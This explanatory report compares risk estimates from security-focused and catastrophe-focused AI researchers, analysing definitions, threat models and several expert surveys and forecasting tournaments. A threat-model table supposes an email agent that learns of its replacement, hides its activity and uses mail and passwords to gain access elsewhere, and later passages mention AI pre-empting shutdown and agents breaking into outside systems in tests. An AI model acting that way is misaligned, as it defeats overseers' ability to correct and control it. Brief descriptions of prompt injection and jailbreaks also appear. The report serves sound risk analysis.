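# Why security-focused and catastrophe-focused AI researchers reach different risk estimates

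## Who are the two groups, and what is a risk estimate?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and some of that disagreement is between two groups. Security-focused researchers study how adversaries attack, steal or misuse AI systems, or use them to attack others. They include specialists in cybersecurity, national security and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data crafted to make a model fail. Catastrophe-focused researchers study whether advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

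A security-focused researcher asks who would want to attack or abuse a new AI system, and what would stop them. A catastrophe-focused researcher asks what the system, or a much more capable successor, would do of its own accord, and whether people could still correct it. The questions differ more sharply than the researchers, many of whom belong to both groups. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who wrote *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the security field, included people from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, described two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe, while McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, found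 a range of competing voices rather than two simple sides.

### Safety and security

The two groups roughly follow an older engineering division between safety and security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. They classify existential threats from misaligned AI as safety problems because nobody set out to cause them.

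Their example comes from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob can detect accidental corruption. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To protect against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means the reverse. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use the same distinction to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Critics had pointed out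 that the bomb-making advice obtained this way was too naive to be of practical use. From a security standpoint that hardly matters, because breaking the system's restriction is a failure whether or not anyone could have built the bomb.

Qi and colleagues also say that the two fields reason differently about likelihood. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so a safety engineer with enough data can estimate how often each kind will occur. An adversary looks for the weakest point and exploits it repeatedly, so a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times may occur every time once an attacker controls the trigger. Safety work typically minimises the average loss over a fixed distribution of situations, while security work minimises the largest loss that an opponent could inflict. This makes *secure enough* hard to define. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that safety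 work can stop when the remaining risk is one that society tolerates, whereas security against an adaptive opponent has only the acceptance criteria that the system's owner chooses.

The division is useful, but it doesn't clearly classify some of the events that matter most here. Suppose someone uses a language model to help make a pathogen and kill a great many people. This is a security matter if we sort by intent, because the harm is deliberate, but a safety matter if we sort by direction, because the harm passes from the system to the world. It may not even involve an attack on an AI system. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose internal numerical parameters are public) can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

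Lin and colleagues accept that misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, often falls on both sides of the boundary they draw. The large international documents include misuse in safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, both in one report on "safety". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts misuse incidents and AI behaviour that undermines human control on the same agenda.

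A misaligned AI agent is also hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. Under Lin and colleagues' definition it is a safety problem, because nobody intended the harm. But defending against a system that plans, evades monitoring and looks for ways around its restrictions is much like defending against a human intruder. Gekker and colleagues count containing potentially malicious AI agents as part of AI security. The specialists they consulted ranked threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities.

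Institutions have changed their vocabulary too. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. The difference is hard to express in some languages. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both safety and security.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

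The word "security" is also ambiguous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* names the laboratories, the models, and the use of AI in attack and defence as the cybersecurity community's main worries about AI. These are different jobs that aim to protect different victims.

Protecting AI systems from attack is the oldest of them. Gekker and colleagues trace it to early work on inputs that fool image classifiers and on poisoned training data, when a model was one narrow component of a larger product. The best-known current attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Attacks on AI systems directly harm whoever relies on those systems.

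Some researchers work on protecting society from AI-enabled attacks, whose victims may never have used the model. In such an attack, the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. These researchers study whether a model makes cyberattacks or biological attacks easier to carry out, and how to give defenders the advantage.

Protecting laboratories from theft is the concern closest to traditional espionage. The assets are trade secrets and, above all, model weights, the parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging these assets. In a distillation attack, a rival steals without breaking in, by questioning a model repeatedly and training its own model on the answers. Rescorla cites a case reported by the AI company Anthropic that involved more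 than three million exchanges.

Expertise in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to the others. An expert on prompt injection has no special knowledge of pathogens, and an expert on protecting model weights may have no considered view on misalignment. The claim that "security experts think the risk is low" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which experts and which risk it refers to.

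### One email agent, two threat models

Security specialists begin with a threat model, which is a description of what they want to protect, who or what could harm it, what abilities that attacker has, and how the harm would happen. Rescorla's version describes the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. Catastrophe-focused researchers can use the same kind of model, although the attacker may then be the AI system itself.

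An AI agent with access to a company's email consists of a language model and a set of tools. The model produces specially structured text requesting an action, and the surrounding software carries it out, for instance by searching the mailbox or sending a reply. The two groups might draw up threat models for this agent along these lines.

| | Security-focused researcher | Catastrophe-focused researcher |
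|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Confidential mail, passwords, and the people in whose name the agent writes | People's ability to see what the agent does, correct it and shut it down |
| From whom or what | An outsider, a dishonest employee or a malicious model provider | The agent itself, if training has left it with aims that nobody intended |
| Abilities | Writing text that the agent will read, and trying again after each failure | Every permission the agent holds, along with skill at planning and at recognising tests |
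| Route to harm | An incoming message contains hidden instructions; the agent summarises it, follows them and forwards private mail | The agent reads of a plan to replace it, hides its activity, and uses mail and passwords to gain access elsewhere |
| Why it matters | Data theft, fraud, a foothold for further intrusion | The same behaviour in a more capable system with wider access might be impossible to reverse |

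The malicious email is one of Rescorla's own examples. The catastrophe-focused column is more conjectural, and few people would expect a company's mail assistant to cause a disaster. But the column's entry on recognising tests has some support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use than they did a year earlier.

Plain accidents fit neither category. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on safety and alignment whose agent began deleting all her messages. There was no attacker, and nothing suggests the agent had a hidden aim. Rescorla regards stories of a superintelligent AI taking over the world as extreme versions of this kind of malfunction. A catastrophe-focused researcher might object that an agent that conceals what it is doing poses a different problem from one that makes mistakes openly. Even so, the practical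 advice overlaps. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, which helps against outside attackers, accidents and misaligned agents.

### What a probability of a one-off event means

Khlaaf sets out an engineering vocabulary in which a risk combines the probability of a hazard becoming reality with its severity. Most of the numbers in the AI debate are only probabilities, for an outcome whose severity is already fixed. One of them, informally called P(doom), is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often quote it without a date or a definition.

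Such a number expresses a degree of belief. An insurer can count how many houses burned down last year, but there is no earlier set of civilisations that built advanced AI to count. Someone who puts an event at 10% should not care whether a prize depends on the event happening or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which ten of the 100 balls are red. One can also check whether about a tenth of the things a forecaster put at 10% over a career came true. Neither check works for extinction, because no one would be left to collect the prize or score the forecast.

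In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026), who writes on cybersecurity, proposes testing people who quote a 10% chance of extinction within a decade by their behaviour, and asks which of them are cashing out their retirement accounts. This is a fair challenge but a weak test, because someone who sincerely believes the 10% figure still sees a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by then and that the money will be useful.

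An estimate must specify the event, the deadline and any conditions before it can be compared with others. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The event and the deadline are clear, but "more than" sets no upper limit, and the statement leaves unclear whether the figure assumes that AI development continues at its present pace.

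People can give different risk estimates for "loss of control" because they define it differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a wording under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where control could still be regained. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, under a loose definition, a chatbot slipping past one of its own guardrails technically qualifies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply the term to agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, though they judge them still far from causing serious harm. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes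 deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two people could expect exactly the same events over the coming decade and still give "loss of control" probabilities of 100% and 1%, because one of them is counting events that have already happened.

The same belief about risk gives different estimates depending on the deadline. If the chance of a catastrophe is just over 1% each year, given that none has happened yet, the chance is about 10% over a decade and about 65% over a century.

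Leaving out a condition can cause as much confusion. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 20% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly all tasks by some date, and a 50% chance of catastrophe by then if it does. If the chance of catastrophe is negligible otherwise, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A colleague who hears the 50% without its condition will think the researcher's overall estimate is five times as high as it is.

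The usual summary of a group's estimates is the median, the middle answer when they are listed in order. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 13%, nearly all of it due to one person. Extreme answers affect the median less, but it doesn't show that anyone said 60%, so a careful survey also reports the spread, meaning how far apart the answers are.

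Many security specialists give no numerical risk estimate. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that recent incidents had generally been security incidents, but declined to predict the future. That reticence fits a field in which, as Qi and colleagues explain, past frequencies are a poor guide to what an opponent will try next.

Forecasting studies have mostly questioned other people. Some are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record. Others are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts about world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave that name to the top performers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of its questions, on subjects such as elections and conflicts, were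 resolved within months, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. Superforecasters get no such feedback on human extinction, and few are AI security researchers, so their estimates cannot stand in for the missing estimates from security researchers.

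## How far apart are the estimates of the two groups?

Security specialists seldom give numbers for loss of control, mass death or extinction, so the nearest available substitute is a survey of people who work on US national security. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside specialists more than 70 questions about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports their answers, which include estimates for all three outcomes. Few of the respondents appear to attack or defend AI systems for a living, so they can represent the security-focused group only loosely. Their estimates for extinction are far below those of prominent catastrophe-focused researchers, though their estimates for loss of control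 may not be lower.

### What national security practitioners expect

The surveyed practitioners each ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation did so for 51%. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, the traditional subject of AI security research, made the top three for 39%. The same share chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is closer to what catastrophe-focused researchers worry about.

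Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the ends of the range, so few were near the median.

They considered mass death much less likely. When asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 40% gave at least 5%. Most respondents gave less than 10%, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the probability of human extinction within the next 50 years below 1%. A person can consistently hold all these views, since AI could operate outside human control without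 killing anyone.

Doubts about the technology do not seem to explain the low estimates for extinction. The median respondent's best guess was that AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains in 2032 and significantly surpass humans by 2038. Twenty people thought AI would never significantly surpass humans. A few rejected the terms altogether, and one wrote that capability for national security could improve whatever anyone believed about human-level AI.

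Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or more, and 24% felt too uncertain to name one. Fifty-six people gave a concrete answer to both this question and the one about a catastrophe by 2050. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. The first two groups together make up the survey's headline result, that 61% see the risk as at or above the level they would accept.

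That result is weaker than it sounds. Sixty-one per cent of 56 is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. Because respondents picked ranges, someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might believe that the risk is 1% and the limit 4%, and would still count towards the 61%. The comparison also combines how large people think the risk is with how much risk they would accept. Someone who sees a 2% risk and would tolerate 0.5% is included in the 61%, while someone who sees a 15% risk and would tolerate 25% is not, even though the second person thinks AI is far more dangerous. These practitioners' probability estimates are therefore a better measure of how large they think the risk is than the 61% figure.

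### How far to trust the survey

The press release misstates the figure for loss of control. It states that 33% of respondents expect AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but 33% is the median probability they gave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report what share of respondents thought loss of control was more likely than not. That share should be between a quarter and a half, because the top quarter of the answers were 75% or higher and the median was below 50%.

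The wording of the event is also uncertain. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the report omits those words and does not reproduce the questionnaire. If an agent escaped a test environment and engineers shut it down the next day, that would fit the report's description but not the press release's. If respondents had the report's description in mind, a median of 33% might even look low.

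The makeup of the sample probably raised the estimates. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked for suggestions of further participants, and paid $150 for a completed survey. People who think the subject is overblown had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who regard AI as an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size to avoid an audience "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample from the same networks would reduce random error, not this bias.

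The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the funder dictated the results, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. But a funder and a recruitment network with an interest in AI risk would both tend to attract worried respondents. If they did, a representative group of practitioners would differ more from the catastrophe-focused researchers than these 111 do. Everyone answered before the first public disclosures of that summer's loss-of-control incidents, so those disclosures did not affect the responses.

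The survey's main weakness for comparing the two groups is that it included few security researchers. Only about 18 respondents (16%) named cybersecurity as an area of expertise, compared with 55% who named technology or technology policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not break down the catastrophe estimates by field. Even if they did, each of those 18 people would account for more than five percentage points of the cybersecurity group's result.

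An optional section on cybersecurity comes closer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 people who answered it as mostly cybersecurity experts, which is hard to reconcile with a total of about 18 such experts. None of the 42 was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and 28% were somewhat confident. About a quarter lacked confidence or thought regaining control might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". That is a sensible answer from an engineer about a particular system, but it doesn't give a probability for the world as a whole.

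### The numbers that catastrophe-focused researchers publish

Catastrophe-focused researchers tend to publish individual estimates. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which covers the public reaction to his statement, includes several others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, though the article gives no deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

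Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, gave no number. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could die if that happens. Calculating a P(doom) from these claims would require his probabilities that someone builds such a system, that alignment doesn't improve enough beforehand, and that mass death follows if control is lost.

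These individuals are a poor sample of their field. Journalists writing about fears of extinction quote people who have them, and an alignment researcher who puts the chance at 0.5% is less newsworthy. Hinton, who became famous for his work on neural networks, and Amodei, who runs a company, are also not typical alignment researchers. Axios adds that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number this way means roughly that the possibility is too serious to dismiss, and might be just as comfortable saying 5% or 20%.

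### What AI researchers in general think

A large survey doesn't rely on a few outspoken people, but it includes many who belong to neither group. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its central question was how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The median answer was 5%, whether or not the question specified the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

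Another version of the question asked about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing extinction or disempowerment, and its median was 10%, twice as high. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so this narrower event can't be more probable than the wider one. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine. If a few words can double a median, a difference of that size between two separate surveys is weak evidence of a difference between the people who answered them.

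We also can't conclude that AI researchers are more worried about extinction than the national security practitioners, a majority of whom gave less than 1%. The practitioners estimated the risk of extinction alone, over 50 years. AI Impacts also included permanent disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive, and either set no deadline or allowed a century. Both differences should raise the researchers' estimates, even if the two groups hold the same beliefs.

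O'Donovan and colleagues object to this kind of question altogether, arguing that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey from University College London. They invited nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability.

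Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, more than any other category, while 4.0% named alignment and control, 3.4% existential risk, and 1.2% security. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It does correct the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. Karanam, who did most of the coding, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The coders could place one answer in up to three categories, so the two groups may overlap, and together they cover at most 7.4% of answers.

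Neither percentage is an estimate of probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening and she sees it every day. Her views would fit both the University College London result and the median in the AI Impacts survey. A researcher who puts the chance at 0.1% might name extinction as her biggest worry because so much would be lost.

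Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on whether people had to think of a worry themselves. When O'Donovan and colleagues let people select several possible harms from a list, 59% of the researchers chose increases in cybercrime, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Only 1.2% had volunteered security as their main worry, and 0.9% fraud. These figures could be used to argue either that AI researchers are very concerned about security or that they hardly think about it.

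The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides little information about security specialists. They sampled researchers who had published papers in the categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. They did not include the separate category for cryptography and security. Researchers who study adversarial attacks could still have entered the sample through their machine learning papers, but the published results don't separate them from other respondents.

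### Experts rating the risks they know best

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comes closest to a breakdown by field. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert estimated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

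Assuming that governments and companies take no further measures specific to AI, experts on weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance that these would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Experts who rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values gave about 17%. With pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the averages fell to 12% and 9%. The misuse experts were therefore, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about their own subject than the misalignment experts were about theirs.

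This does not show that security-focused researchers have the higher P(doom), because the study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A computer worm that cost the world economy $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the harms they were asking about already cost more than that each year. They point out that the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%.

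The 24 estimates also don't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how much the risks overlap. Assuming no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and if all the risks referred to the same few events, the combined chance might be little more than the highest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers against inferring that it is high.

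The experts don't divide neatly into two groups either. On average, each claimed expertise in more than eight risks, for about 2,300 claims in total. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 103 in the security of AI systems, and 125 in misalignment, but the number who claimed all three is unknown. An expert could claim expertise in misalignment without taking it seriously as a possible cause of catastrophe. In written comments on misalignment, some experts called it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current types of AI.

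Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own specialities. The study also reports averages rather than medians, so the 21% and the 17% are better evidence of how experts rank risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

They have published their data, however. Experts in AI security and experts in misalignment could both have rated "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. If the public files keep each person's answers together, someone could compare the two groups' ratings of that category, leaving out people who belong to both.

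### Which figures can be compared

None of these surveys put the same questions about catastrophe to separate samples of security-focused and catastrophe-focused researchers, and none separately sampled people who publish on adversarial machine learning or computer security. *Expert Survey* covered both safety and security research, but its 53 participants rated the importance and tractability of 105 research areas and gave no probability of disaster. The size of the gap between the two groups' estimates is therefore unknown, but the gap between some prominent catastrophe-focused researchers and a group of national security practitioners can be roughly measured.

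Estimates with different events and deadlines can still be compared when one event includes the other. Extinction within ten years is also extinction within 50 years, so anyone who gives the first more than 10% must also give the second more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate for extinction within ten years is more than ten times what most of the practitioners gave for 50 years. The difference over the same 50 years could be larger. If he thought the risk would stay at 10% in each decade that humanity survived, his 50-year estimate would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

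The gap is smaller for mass death. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger about extinction must also put the chance of AI killing more than ten million people before 2050 above 10%, and about a quarter of the practitioners put it at 10% or higher. Those practitioners may not agree with him about extinction, since they may be thinking of a terrible pandemic that most of humanity survives, but they don't think AI is safe.

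The two groups may not differ on loss of control. A practitioner might see a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years without more robust alignment, and interpret Christiano's expectation of permanent loss of control in that case as 80%. That practitioner's estimate would be 32% (40% × 80%), almost exactly the survey's median of 33%. Both inputs are hypothetical, and many respondents may have had something much milder in mind than Christiano did. Still, the median doesn't support the idea that people in security think AI will stay under control.

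Choosing outspoken individuals to represent the catastrophe-focused group makes the gap look wider than it probably is, while recruiting practitioners who already care about AI risk makes it look narrower. The tenfold difference in extinction estimates is large enough that it probably reflects a real disagreement, but its exact size is unreliable.

The table sets out the main figures. Where the last column names no partner, comparing the figure with another in the table would mislead.

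| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operating outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%; middle half 15% to 75% | No figure here; unclear whether control could return |
| The same practitioners | AI kills more than ten million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% | Hubinger, whose figure implies more than 10% for this event |
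| The same practitioners | Human extinction | 50 years | Majority below 1% | Hubinger, whose figure implies more than 10% for this event |
| Evan Hubinger, in Axios | Human extinction | Ten years | More than 10% | The practitioners' figures for mass death and extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in Axios | Human extinction | None given | 10% to 20% | The practitioners' figure for extinction, only loosely |
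| Dario Amodei, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | No figure here; the event is undefined |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | Median 5% | Hinton's, loosely; the event here is wider |
| Experts on weapons and cyberattacks, Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from that risk | 2030 | Average 21% | The misalignment experts' figure, as a measure of concern about each subject |
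| Experts on misalignment, Saeri and colleagues | The same level of harm, from misalignment | 2030 | Average about 17% | The weapons and cyberattacks experts' figure, with the same caution |
| AI researchers, O’Donovan and colleagues | Existential risk named as the biggest worry | None | 3.4% of answers | No figure here; it is not a probability |

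## How do experts and superforecasters differ when asked the same questions?

The estimates collected so far are hard to compare because different people answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps to run, has avoided this problem by asking experts and superforecasters the same questions. It did this in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and, since June 2025, in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same panel repeatedly with new questions. In the XPT, AI experts gave much higher probabilities of AI-caused catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters did. In LEAP, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did for a far smaller disaster.

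### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams counts 89 superforecasters in a summary on biological risks. A companion summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the reverse, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table records answers about AI from 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

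Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words.

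The organisers spent about six months on definitions. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. AI extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. Everyone estimated the probability of each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction after it happens, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Tetlock and two colleagues had recommended this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions came. The hope is that people who have thought hard about a question and know the best arguments on each side can also predict what other careful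 people will conclude. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written explanations, to give participants a reason to try to persuade one another.

The drawback of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards skill at predicting other forecasters as well as knowledge of the world. In both groups, participants with higher scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence for the low estimates. Superforecasters as a group also outscored experts. Hadshar attributes this to superforecasters being better at predicting each other, since the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may have had little to do with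 insight into AI.

### What the two groups predicted

Hadshar gives these medians for the AI questions:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
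| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

By 2100 the AI experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely that group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The answer by 2100 is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which is not much of a disagreement. Over that period, most of the gap concerns whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity at all. (These are ratios of medians, so no individual need have held exactly these views.)

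Experts across all fields gave a median estimate of 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. These extinction figures are easy to confuse with the ones for extinction caused by AI, which were 3% and 0.38%. Karger gives the correct AI figures in the interview but later quotes them as 6% and 1%.

Estimates varied widely within each group. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed with each other most, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. These ranges are wider than the eightfold difference between medians,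 and knowing which group someone belongs to would not let us guess their estimate with any confidence.

Experts were not more pessimistic than superforecasters about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger explains that asteroid impacts have a base rate, a record of how often they have happened, and forecasters who start from the same record tend to reach similar estimates. Advanced AI has no such record, so people must decide which past events resemble it. Someone who compares AI to electricity will reach a very different estimate from someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species.

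Participants also disagreed about how the harm would come about. Those who doubted extinction argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would fight back. They thought people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants replied that people would hand over control because it would be so much more efficient, that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. There was less disagreement about what AI would be able to do. The median AI expert expected advanced AI by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, and superforecasters only 2% to 3%. The superforecasters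 seem to have imagined that the world would adopt very capable machines gradually.

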